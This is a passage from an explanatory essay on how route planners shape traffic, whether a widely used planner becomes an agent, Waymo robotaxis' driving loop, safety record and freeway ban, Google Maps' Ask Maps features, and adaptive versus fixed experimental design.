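The last arrangement is hard to maintain with a tool. Each of the other 3,500 drivers could save more than 20 minutes by using the link, and would see this in an app that showed the true travel times.

Apps can have an effect similar to building a road when they show drivers a shortcut that only the neighbours used to know. They may also give many drivers the same news at once. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) tested this with AI agents that chose between two roads over many rounds. When plain numerical reports replaced an advisory that included a warning, 96 to 100 percent of the agents chose the road that had been almost empty in the round before, and the average trip took 94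 to 100 minutes. The swings then became smaller, and the average in the later rounds was 67 to 74 minutes. As the title indicates, people responded differently to the warning, so the experiment is weak evidence about human drivers.

### Measuring what apps do to traffic

The effect of navigation apps on a city is hard to measure because there is no identical city without them to compare it with. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They took the trips from the GPS records of private cars and requested routes for them from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. They raised the share of drivers who followed an app from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, and ran each step ten times with different drivers. The remaining drivers took roughly the fastest route, with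 random deviations to imitate imperfect knowledge.

As more drivers used an app, traffic eventually converged on fewer roads. When every driver used one, the number of road segments in use fell by 12 to 14 percent in Florence, 4 to 7 percent in Milan and 10 to 14 percent in Rome. Carbon dioxide emissions followed a less regular pattern. In heavy traffic, they fell at first in all three cities. In Milan, they kept falling with Google Maps and TomTom and ended 19 to 22 percent lower. In Rome, four of the six services eventually raised emissions 0.5 to 9.1 percent above the level with no app. TomTom's "eco" routes, which take fuel consumption into account, showed similar trends.

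The simulation probably exaggerates how strongly real apps concentrate traffic. The researchers requested routes for future dates, so the services used typical traffic instead of live speeds and couldn't respond to jams that their advice had helped cause. A real app would start sending drivers elsewhere. Cornacchia and colleagues also cite a Google simulation of Salt Lake City in which Google's routing reduced travel time by 6.5 percent and emissions by 1.7 percent. Both results could be right, since the effect differs between cities and depends on how many people already use an app.

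Apps can also affect whether people drive at all. Jerch, La Nauze and Peng studied Google Maps' gradual introduction of live bus and train tracking across 128 transit systems. Three years after a system got live tracking, ridership per person was 14 percent higher, and survey data showed commuters switching from cars.

Averages for a whole city can hide the streets that receive the diverted cars. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns' streets* cites a local official who said that apps were too quick to send drivers onto secondary roads in France, sometimes when the main road was hardly congested. Another interviewee complained that Waze uses its own classification of roads and doesn't distinguish streets that lead to schools or hospitals from other urban streets. The weight that the planner assigns to each road reflects only what someone has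 put into it, so it can include the driver's minutes but leave out the time a child waits to cross.

Streetsblog California's *Legislative Update* (2026) describes a new California law, AB 2015, as a way to stop apps from sending through traffic down quiet neighbourhood streets. For now, the law orders a pilot study, as El Comercio's *California pone en la mira a Google Maps, Waze y otras apps* explains. The state transport department has until 1 January 2029 to report on congestion, road wear, crashes and emergency response times. The law doesn't ban any app or require different routes.

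### Routing for the whole network

In 2018 Alexandre Bayen, a traffic researcher at Berkeley, suggested that apps should deliberately spread drivers over different routes. The companies might not like the idea, according to Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018), because it would require competitors to work together. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one simulation study in which routes chosen for the common good cut the time lost in congestion by up to 30 percent, or one to three minutes per driver.

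Bayen later worked with Google on its six-month experiment with busy road segments in ten cities. The researchers switched the higher routing penalties for those segments on and off for a whole city at once because drivers share the same roads. If they had rerouted a random half of the drivers, the other half would also have had emptier roads, and comparing the two groups would have missed much of the effect.

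Arora and Kreidieh report that speeds on the targeted segments rose by around 2 percent at the median. On all the segments that gained or lost traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35 percent, or 0.5 percent at the busiest times. At 0.35 percent, a half-hour drive entirely on those roads would be about six seconds shorter. The improvement was uneven. iCulture's *Dit is waarom Google Maps je onlangs een langere route liet rijden* reports an increase of about 4.6 percent on the targeted roads in Los Angeles. It also mentions that much faster roads might attract more cars in the long run, an effect that a six-month trial on alternating days would be unlikely to show.

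RedState's hostile opinion piece *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* (2026) reports that the drivers who received a different route lost about 30 seconds per trip. It objects that Google didn't ask them, and that nobody outside the company can inspect the trip data. Without that data, independent researchers can't repeat the analysis, although the journal *Nature Cities* reviewed the study and Google released the statistical code. The results are still more informative than a simulation because they come from real drivers who were free to ignore the advice.

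That freedom makes it harder to plan for the whole network. *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025) calculates the best overall traffic flows, then takes into account that only some drivers will follow the recommendations. *An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation* (2025) coordinates many vehicles with large language models. Its traffic maps from a simulation of New York show less crowding in the centre than when Dijkstra's algorithm chooses the routes. *A general framework for nonlocal traffic flow models on networks* (2026) describes citywide routing that changes over time as little studied.

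### Is it still only a tool?

Karnofsky would still call a route planner with a hundred million users a tool, since each driver can refuse the route. The number of users doesn't change what the program does for any one of them. A printed timetable also affects when and where crowds travel, and people don't call it an agent.

Gwern gives the opposite answer in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argues that the whole purpose of directions is for people to follow them, so the software changes the traffic and drivers become "appendages" of the supposed tool. He adds that planning for each driver separately can make an area's traffic worse, as in Braess's paradox. On this view, the drivers carry out the action, their phones send back the result, and the software uses it to plan the next routes.

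Gwern is right that a route planner's advice changes the traffic, which in turn changes its later advice, but this loop isn't enough to make the planner an agent in any useful sense. An ordinary planner responds to a jam caused by its own advice exactly as it would to one caused by a burst water main. It doesn't compare possible answers by how they would affect traffic. Karnofsky's argument that a tool has no reason to trick its user rests on the absence of this kind of comparison.

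When a system routes traffic for the whole network by estimating how many drivers will comply, it selects what to display by its effect on people's behaviour. In Google's experiment, engineers chose the road segments in advance and studied the results, so people still controlled the process. If a program adjusted the routing weights every night to improve the next day's speeds, it would meet the definition of an agent, with drivers carrying out its actions. Drivers would see the same screen and could still reject a route, but their approval would cover only a single trip, and none of them could approve or refuse the plan for the city.

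## Navigation systems that act for the user

A driver who dislikes a recommended route can ignore it. In a robotaxi, a taxi with nobody at the wheel, the passenger enters a destination and the car chooses the route and drives it. Karnofsky thought no reasonable person would be tempted to connect Maps to a car in this way. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest American robotaxi service.

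### The loop inside the car

Waymo's cars have cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. They also carry detailed maps that the company prepares in advance. Designs differ between companies, and a single neural network may do several of the jobs below, but the loop generally goes like this:

1. The car senses its surroundings. It finds the vehicles, people and objects nearby and works out its own position on the map.
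2. It predicts what the other road users will do in the next few seconds. A cyclist coming up behind a parked van, for example, will probably swing out to pass it.
3. It compares possible paths and speeds, such as slowing down behind the cyclist or overtaking, and chooses one.
4. It steers, brakes or accelerates along the first small part of that path.
5. It takes new sensor readings and starts again, many times a second.

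The prediction and the choice of path amount to the search in Karnofsky's pseudocode, applied to a few seconds of driving. The car replaces each plan before carrying out most of it. At 50 km/h, with ten passes through the loop each second, it moves 1.4 metres before it has a new plan. If the cyclist stops behind the van instead of swinging out, the next plan can account for that.

To find the way to the station, the loop calls a route planner, which can run the same kind of search over a road graph as a phone does. The planner still only returns a route, but to the driving software instead of a person. The division between planning and driving is visible when the rules change. Waymo took its cars off all American freeways (motorways) in November 2026, and Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy* reports that passengers in the affected cities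 could still order rides, on routes that avoid freeways. For a route planner this is much like a request to avoid tolls, so nobody has to teach the car to drive differently, though trips can take much longer.

### Why suggestions come too late

At 100 km/h a car covers 27.8 metres a second. A person who takes 1.5 seconds to react therefore travels

27.8 × 1.5 ≈ 42 metres

before touching the brake. Stopping then takes about another 55 metres on a dry road, if the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. A system that displayed the word "brake" and left the rest to the driver would need 97 metres. One that applied the brakes itself after a tenth of a second would need 58. If a lorry has shed its load 80 metres ahead, the second car stops with room to spare and the first hits the load at about 55 km/h.

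There would also be too many suggestions for any passenger to approve one by one, since ten decisions a second add up to 18,000 in half an hour.

Some cars steer and brake themselves while a person watches and stays ready to take over. IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers, warns in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that people's attention fades when supervision is monotonous and that many drivers trust these systems too much. Waymo's cars are Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, which means they do all the driving without supervision, but only under certain conditions. Level 5, which would have no such conditions, doesn't exist yet.

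Waymo employs remote staff. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, explains that they advise a car at its request when it can't interpret a situation. On a quiet street, the car can usually stop and wait for an answer. At 70 miles per hour, it travels more than 300 metres during a ten-second wait. Remote staff are therefore useful mainly after the car has slowed down, and the decision to slow down has to come from the car's own control loop.

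### How robotaxis compare with human drivers

Waymo provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. The company says it operates in 15 metropolitan areas, but Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counts 13 operating areas. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, cites state data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026. The same data show that the cars carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles. Amazon's Zoox, Tesla and Motional are also expanding, but Waymo is well ahead of them.

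By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo publishes these crash rates, which count every crash regardless of who was at fault:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

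The first row amounts to about three serious crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. Waymo also reports 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86 percent fewer with cyclists.

Waymo's crashes are hard to compare fairly with those of human drivers, because Waymo has to report far smaller bumps than people do. The company therefore concentrates on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags. Its human figures come from police records in the cities where it operates. Its researcher Kristofer Kusano explains in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) that the team filters these records by vehicle type, road type and area. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. It also raises the human injury rate, because people fail to report an estimated 32 percent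 of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The other two rows are not corrected this way, which probably favours the human drivers.

In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the insurers' institute, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read accounts of 736 crashes involving highly automated cars from several companies between 2021 and 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent of them to the police, even with doubtful cases included. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes without a human driver, over about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. This was 68 percent lower, with a margin of error from 60 to 75 percent. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco,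 and it was 4 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. The sample was too small to confirm that Waymo's cars were safer for cyclists.

For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark expects human drivers to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Some of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Waymo also compares its cars with drivers in the busy districts where the cars operate, whereas the institute's figure covers a wide urban area that includes Oakland. Even against the lower benchmark, Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 47 percent lower. The size of the advantage is uncertain, but Waymo's choice of comparison probably doesn't explain all of it. The institute's study isn't entirely independent of the company, since two of its three authors joined Kusano and others in writing a checklist for such comparisons.

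Teoh and colleagues point out that the average human driver includes drunk, distracted and aggressive ones, so a car that beats the average isn't necessarily as safe as a careful driver. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes they studied were empty, which reduced injuries because fewer people were there to be hurt. They consider this a real benefit, though one that extra robotaxi traffic could cancel. Quartz (2026) cites analysts who object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

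Raw crash counts are less informative than crash rates per mile. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo was involved in 536 of California's 572 autonomous vehicle crashes by 19 November 2026. This mostly reflects how much more Waymo drives. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it added cars, while its crash rate per mile fell.

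The most important gap is that both comparisons exclude freeways. A car could have an excellent record on city streets and still drive badly through freeway roadworks, and this seems to be roughly what happened.

### When the car makes the mistake

If a phone recommends a closed road, the driver sees the barrier and turns round. A robotaxi has to detect the barrier itself, and if it doesn't, it drives through it. It can also fail by stopping where a human driver would have carried on.

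During San Francisco's power cut of December 2025, robotaxis shut down in the street and had no drivers to move them. Remote staff are a weak remedy because so many cars may need them at once. Suppose 20 people each take half a minute to help a car. They can help 40 cars a minute, so if 200 cars stop together, the last one blocks the road for five minutes. On an ordinary day, the same staff might have nothing to do.

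California has since given emergency officials some control over the cars. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced new rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, as California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* explains, and police can cite a company for its cars' traffic violations. Officials can also mark an area on a map that a company's cars must leave or avoid within two minutes. They can use this to clear a street where there is a fire, provided the cars can still move.

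Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after several passed school buses with red lights flashing and the stop arm out, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo's recalls are largely software updates, which it has to register with the government as recalls. The update may not have settled the matter, because federal reviews of how the cars respond to school buses and emergency vehicles were still open in late November 2026, as Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports. In May, Waymo also paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were driving into flooded streets.

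Designers can't prevent both needless stops and failures to stop by adjusting the car's caution alone. A very cautious car stops in traffic whenever something looks odd, but reducing its caution makes it more likely to keep going when it should stop. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026) mentions reports that Waymo had made its driving software more aggressive for more confident driving, and that this might explain some rash behaviour.

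The freeway closures are the clearest case, because the problem came back after Waymo tried to fix it. Its robotaxis started using California freeways in November 2025. In May 2026, a car carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancée drove into a construction zone, sped up and kept going with police behind it. Slade wrote afterwards that he had "felt utterly helpless", and a passenger could do little in that situation. Waymo stopped its freeway rides that month and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, after its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, describes the update as meant to help the cars handle construction and emergency closures. The cars returned to freeways in the summer.

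On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company then suspended freeway rides everywhere. It later announced another recall, of about 4,500 cars, after counting 11 entries into closed freeway lanes since the start of October. It said the latest of these caused no collisions or injuries.

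A software update can correct a mistake in every car at once. But cars that run the same software may also all make the same mistake, as the three cars near Burlingame did on one stretch of road. Prepared maps may contribute, since they can be out of date where a construction crew has just changed the road. A human driver with an outdated map has the same problem but will normally follow the cones.

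Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo continues to test on freeways, for now with trained specialists back behind the wheel.

### Google Maps begins to act

Google Maps has moved towards acting for its users in smaller steps during 2026. In March it introduced Ask Maps, a chatbot that answers questions such as where to charge a phone without queuing for coffee. According to Daniel, it draws on information about more than 300 million places and can propose stops for a long trip. Ask Maps searches and recommends, but the user chooses a place and then books a table or starts the navigation with a few taps.

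The August update lets people order food in the conversation. Engadget's *Now you can chat with Google Maps to order food* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a Google director asked for avocado toast and an oat milk latte near her home. Ask Maps listed some cafés, she picked one, and the chatbot started the order through Google's partners. The article doesn't specify when a customer confirms the payment. For hotels, Ask Maps compares prices and checks which rooms are free, but the user books on a partner's website.

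The same update includes an approval step for changes to the map itself. If a shop has new opening hours, a volunteer contributor can upload a photo of the sign, and Ask Maps drafts the correction. Ask Maps submits the changes only after the contributor confirms them, and Google then reviews them as it would a manual edit.

In November, Ask Maps became able to look for appointments, at first only in the United States. Google states in *New Ask Maps features to help with holiday travel and prep* that users can have it find beauty, pet care, car and home repair appointments online and call local businesses. If a user asks for a manicure at four o'clock, for example, Ask Maps shows the open slots at nearby businesses, to make it easy "to decide what to book".

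Engadget's *Google Maps' chatbot can find appointments and call to book them* (2026) goes further than Google, saying that the chatbot phones businesses to book appointments. The article reproduces a post by Google's Miriam Daniel, which mentions only checking open slots and calling businesses "for you". That could mean either asking about times or reserving one. Google's announcement doesn't state that Ask Maps completes a booking, and its description of the results suggests that at least the choice stays with the user.

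Even if Ask Maps only calls to ask about free slots, it has started to act to gather information. A call to a hairdresser could count as one of the safe look-ups that Karnofsky allowed a tool, but it takes up the time of whoever answers, which a search of stored opening hours doesn't. If the chatbot also reserves the slot, a misunderstanding can leave the user with an unwanted appointment and perhaps a cancellation fee. The user can prevent this by checking a confirmation before the chatbot books, because a manicure isn't urgent in the way an emergency stop is.

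## How experiments are planned, and when results must steer the next one

When Ask Maps calls a hairdresser about a free slot, the answer is already in the salon's diary. But a chemist has to run a new reaction to find out how hot it can get before it fails, and every attempt uses time and material.

Suppose the reactor has 1,024 temperature settings. The reaction works at the lowest setting and every setting up to some limit, and fails above it. The chemist has no idea where the limit is, so each setting is equally likely to be the highest one that works. Each test runs the reaction at one setting to see whether it works.

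The chemist can write down all the tests in advance (a fixed plan) or choose later tests based on earlier results (an adaptive design). For this reaction, an adaptive design reduces the number of tests from 1,023 to 10, but for some other problems it saves none.

### What a test is expected to teach

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley described how to compare experiments by the information they are likely to produce, as *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* recounts. The usual measure is the expected information gain, which is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty after the result:

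gain = *H*(now) − average of *H*(after the result)

Here *H* is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all possible answers, where *p* is the probability of each answer. For *n* equally likely answers, the entropy is log₂ *n*, so the chemist starts with log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of uncertainty.

Suppose the chemist considers testing setting 257. With probability 1/4 the reaction will fail, which leaves 256 possible limits, or 8 bits. With probability 3/4 it will work, which leaves 768 possible limits, or 9.58 bits. The average uncertainty afterwards is

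0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 9.58 = 9.19 bits,

so the expected gain is 0.81 bits. Setting 513 is a better choice because either result leaves 512 possible limits, or 9 bits, for a gain of exactly 1 bit. No test with two outcomes can do better than that on average. Setting 2 would be a poor choice. A failure there would settle the question at once, but it has a probability of only 1 in 1,024, and the expected gain is about 0.01 bits.

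A result can be hard to predict without being informative. The chemist can't predict a coin toss, for example, but learns nothing about the reaction from it. The measure also counts every bit equally, whereas the value of information depends on whether the knowledge would lead to a better choice.

*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) reviews ways of calculating the gain. The calculation needs the chemist's initial beliefs, written as probabilities, and a simulator that produces likely results for any proposed experiment. For a test with two outcomes, it then takes one line of arithmetic. When the result is a measured number, a program usually has to simulate many possible results and run further simulations for each, so a thousand results with a thousand further simulations each require a million. Newer methods first train an approximation and then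 reuse it, so the two computing loads add up instead of multiplying.

### From 1,023 tests to 10

If the chemist has to start every test before seeing any results, the single round needs 1,023 tests, one for every setting except the lowest. Without a test at setting 700, for example, the chemist couldn't tell a limit of 699 from a limit of 700. *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds* (Brânzei, Paparas and Recker, 2020) similarly explains that a single round needs so many queries because the searcher has one chance to ask and must prepare for every possible combination of answers.

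With two rounds, the chemist can begin with 31 evenly spaced settings, which divide the range into 32 blocks of 32. The results show which block contains the limit, and 31 more tests inside that block find it. That makes 62 tests. More rounds reduce the total further:

| Rounds | Tests in each round | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 3 | 9, 9 and 10 | 28 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
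| 10 | 1 | 10 |

With ten rounds, the chemist tests the middle of the remaining range each time and discards half of it. Each test provides one bit of information, so ten tests remove all 10 bits of uncertainty. With a single round, the chemist needs 1,023 tests to get the same 10 bits, an average of about a hundredth of a bit per test.

The general rule follows from counting blocks. In each round, *k* tests divide the remaining range into *k* + 1 blocks. The limit may turn out to be in the largest block, which contains at least 1/(*k* + 1) of the remaining possibilities. After *r* rounds, an unlucky chemist therefore still has at least *n*/(*k* + 1)^*r* possibilities out of the original *n*. To be sure of having only one left, the chemist needs

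(*k* + 1)^*r* ≥ *n*.

Dividing the range as evenly as possible in every round achieves this. For example, three tests divide the range into four parts, so five rounds can distinguish 4⁵, or 1,024, possibilities. Computer scientists know the same problem as searching a sorted table with several processors at once, which Snir analysed in *On Parallel Searching* (1985). *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing, Machine-Checked in Lean 4* (Huseynzade, 2025) gives Snir's exact result, that searching a table of *n* entries takes log(*n* + 1)/log(*p* + 1) steps, rounded up, with *p* comparisons in each. This is the same as the chemist's rule, because a table of 1,023 entries has 1,024 places where a new entry could go.

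Adding a second round cuts the number of tests by 961, and adding eight more cuts it by only another 52. The plan with the fewest tests may therefore not be the cheapest. If each test costs €20 and preparing the reactor costs €1,000 per round, a plan with one round costs €21,460 in total, two rounds €3,240, three rounds €3,560 and ten rounds €10,200.

The rule assumes that every test gives the right answer. Suppose 5 percent of the results are wrong. The chance that all ten tests in the halving method are right is 0.95¹⁰, or 60 percent, and one wrong result permanently sends the search into the wrong half. Running each test three times and taking the majority raises the chance to 93 percent but requires 30 tests. The errors also reduce the expected gain from the best test to 0.71 bits, so even an ideal method would need about 14 tests on average. The plan with 1,023 tests is less vulnerable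 to errors because a single failure among dozens of successes can be recognized as a likely error.

The rule also assumes a single limit. If the reaction works at only one of the 1,024 settings, the chemist can't tell from a failure at setting 513 whether to go up or down. Brânzei and colleagues also analysed this kind of search, and their formula gives about 1,024 tests in one round, 768 on average in two rounds and 512 on average when the tests run one at a time. Adaptive design only halves the work here, and does so because the chemist can stop after finding the right setting.

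### When a fixed plan loses nothing

For some problems, the best plan is the same whatever the results turn out to be. Suppose the chemist wants to measure how strongly an instrument responds to a dose. The reading is an unknown number *θ* times the dose, plus random noise. If the noise follows the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and its variance *s*² is known, then after doses *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the remaining variance of *θ* is

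1 / (1/*v* + (*x*₁² + *x*₂² + …)/*s*²),

where *v* is the variance before the experiment. The readings don't appear in this formula. They change the best estimate of *θ* but have no effect on how uncertain that estimate is.

*Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* (2016) has a small example with two experiments, an initial variance of 9, a noise variance of 1 and settings between 0.1 and 3. With those numbers, the highest dose is the best choice both times under the formula. The variance falls to 0.110 after one measurement and 0.055 after two, whether the first reading was 2 or 20, so the chemist gains nothing by looking at that reading before choosing the second dose.

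This also holds when there are many unknown numbers, as long as the model is linear in them and the noise is normal. *Risk-Aware Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) derives the general formula, in which the remaining uncertainty depends only on the design. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) points out a drawback of the same kind of model, which is that the program chooses the same designs even if the model is wrong. Two measurements at dose 3 can't show that the response is a curve, so a chemist who doubted the model would add one at 1.5, although the formula gives no reason to.

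In *Adaptive Submodularity*, Golovin and Krause (2010) describe a network of wireless sensors. Batteries limit how often the network can report, so a program selects a few sensors and predicts the readings of the rest. They used 46 temperature sensors in a laboratory building and 357 traffic sensors along a California highway. They assumed the readings were jointly normal, so the uncertainty of the predictions depends on which sensors report, not on what they measure.

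Adaptive selection becomes useful again if sensors can fail, because the program can replace a failed sensor with one nearby. But the benefit is limited if the failures are independent. Golovin and Krause cite a proof that the best fixed selection then achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 percent, of the expected value of the best adaptive one.

The result also depends on the chemist knowing how noisy the measurements are. If the chemist doesn't know, the first few readings help show how many more are needed.

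### Looking for the best recipe

The goal matters as well. A chemist who wants the highest possible yield doesn't need accurate figures for every bad recipe. Bayesian optimisation is a common method for this kind of search. According to Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, it suits trials that take minutes or hours and works best with fewer than 20 adjustable quantities. It proceeds as follows:

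1. The program fits a model to the past results. This is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar recipes give similar yields. For every untested recipe, it gives a predicted yield and a typical error, which is small close to recipes that the chemist has tested and large far away from them.
2. A scoring rule, called the acquisition function, gives each candidate a number.
3. The chemist, or a machine, tries the recipe with the highest score.
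4. The program adds the result to its data, updates the model and starts again.

This is Tallinn's main loop with a score that also takes uncertainty into account. The most common score is the expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the new result would beat the best one so far, with a worse result counting as zero. If *b* is the best yield so far, *μ* the prediction and *σ* the typical error, then

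expected improvement = (*μ* − *b*) Φ(*z*) + *σ* φ(*z*), with *z* = (*μ* − *b*)/*σ*.

Φ(*z*) is the probability that the recipe beats the record, and φ is the height of the bell curve at *z*. Suppose the best yield so far is 70 percent, and there are three candidates:

| Recipe | Predicted yield | Typical error | Chance of beating 70 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 1 | 84% | 1.08 |
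| B | 66 | 10 | 34% | 2.30 |
| C (similar to B) | 64 | 8 | 23% | 1.05 |

The program picks B, even though B will probably disappoint, because it could turn out much better than 70, while A can hardly exceed 73. A rule that scored only the chance of beating the record would pick A. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) credits Močkus with proposing the expected improvement in 1978 to also take the size of the improvement into account. If the measurements have no noise, a recipe the chemist has already tried scores zero, as *Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization Via Subspace Acquisition Functions* (2024) notes, so the program won't suggest it again.

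The next experiment depends on B's yield. If B yields 78 percent, that sets a record too high for A to beat. The model also raises its prediction for the similar recipe C, perhaps to 73 percent with a typical error of 5, which gives C an expected improvement of 0.42 and makes it a better choice than A. If B yields 58 percent, the model lowers its prediction for C, and A is the better choice. With a fixed plan, researchers would have to choose between A and C without knowing B's yield.

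In a Gaussian process, as in the linear model, a new measurement reduces the uncertainty by the same amount whatever the result, provided the assumptions about noise and similarity stay fixed. A chemist who only wanted an accurate map of all the yields could therefore plan the whole series in advance. But the model's predictions depend on the results, so a search for the best recipe benefits from using earlier results to choose each new experiment.

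### How much a fixed plan can lose

In *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008) proposed the adaptivity gap to measure the benefit of adapting for a class of problems. It is the largest ratio, across the class, of the best adaptive policy's expected value to that of the best fixed plan. When the goal is to minimize the value, the ratio is inverted. A gap of 1 means that the best fixed plan does as well as the best adaptive policy on every problem in the class.

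They studied how to fill a knapsack with items whose sizes are revealed only when they are packed. They note that the same mathematics applies to scheduling jobs of unknown length before a deadline. One of their examples, converted into hours, could describe an instrument that is available for ten hours. Job 1 takes 2 or 6 hours with equal probability, job 2 takes 8 hours, and job 3 takes 4 or 9 hours with equal probability. Every finished job counts equally, and a job that runs past the ten hours counts for nothing and ends the session.

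The best fixed order finishes 1.5 jobs on average. An adaptive scheduler also starts with job 1. If job 1 takes 2 hours, the scheduler runs job 2, which exactly fills the rest of the session. If job 1 takes 6 hours, the scheduler runs job 3, which finishes in time if it takes 4 hours. This finishes 1.75 jobs on average, 7/6 times as many as the best fixed order.

Dean and colleagues proved that the ratio never exceeds 4 for problems of this kind. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, found cases in which it reaches 1.37, so the largest possible ratio is between 1.37 and 4. They focused on a harsher version in which an overrun destroys everything collected so far, as when a drone carrying samples runs out of battery. For this version, they found that the largest possible ratio is between 2 and 8.47. They also showed that checking the remaining capacity once can improve on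 the best fixed plan by up to 69 percent, but no more.

The chemist's temperature search has no such ceiling. Golovin and Krause use the same example, with an unknown threshold among *n* positions, and show that the number of tests grows in proportion to *n* for a fixed plan but with log *n* for repeated halving. With 1,024 settings, the fixed plan needs about 100 times as many tests, and the ratio keeps rising with the number of settings. The two problems differ in how much one result affects the remaining choices. A job that finishes early leaves the scheduler more time, but most of the other jobs are still worth running, whereas a reaction that fails at setting 513 makes it pointless to test the 511 higher settings.

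The adaptivity gap compares the best possible policies, whether or not anyone can find them. Dean and colleagues give an example in which the best policy for *n* items has at least as many possible endings as there are ways to choose half of the items, which is 184,756 for 20 items. Golovin and Krause identified a large class of problems in which a much simpler policy works well. These problems have diminishing returns: the expected benefit of a test never rises as results from other tests come in. Choosing whichever test looks best at each step then achieves at least 63 percent of the expected value of the best policy with the same number of tests.

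### Batches and slow experiments

Many experiments can run at the same time, so a batch takes no longer than a single experiment. A laboratory plate with 96 small wells can hold 96 reactions at once, and two rounds of 96 tests would be enough to search 97², or 9,409, temperature settings. A plant breeder may get only one round a year, so a search in ten rounds would take a decade. Large batches make sense in both cases, although *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (2021) notes that results from a batch can't guide the choice of other experiments in it, and that batch design is in general worse than the best sequential policy.

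The highest-scoring candidates don't necessarily make a good batch. Recipes B and C are similar, so testing both at once may partly waste a trial. One simple remedy is to select B, pretend its result equalled the prediction, update the model and then select the next recipe. This reduces the model's uncertainty by the right amount even if the predicted yield is wrong, because the reduction doesn't depend on the result.

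For problems with diminishing returns, running tests in batches can come close to choosing each test after seeing the previous results. *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) gives a method for choosing among *n* possible tests that guarantees almost 63 percent of the expected value of the best policy that runs *k* tests one at a time. The number of batches it needs grows only with log *n* times log *k*.

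A plan with few rounds can still require a lot of work. *Stochastic Submodular Cover with Limited Adaptivity* (2018) discusses an example similar to this survey. A team has to inspect 1,000 fields. One satellite photograph shows all of them except one, which is hidden by a cloud, and nobody knows in advance which one. With two rounds, the team orders the photograph and then visits the missing field. With one round, it has to send someone to all 1,000 fields, because any field it leaves out might be the hidden one. The paper extends the idea to *r* rounds and constructs problems in which the extra work still grows roughly as *n*^(1/*r*).

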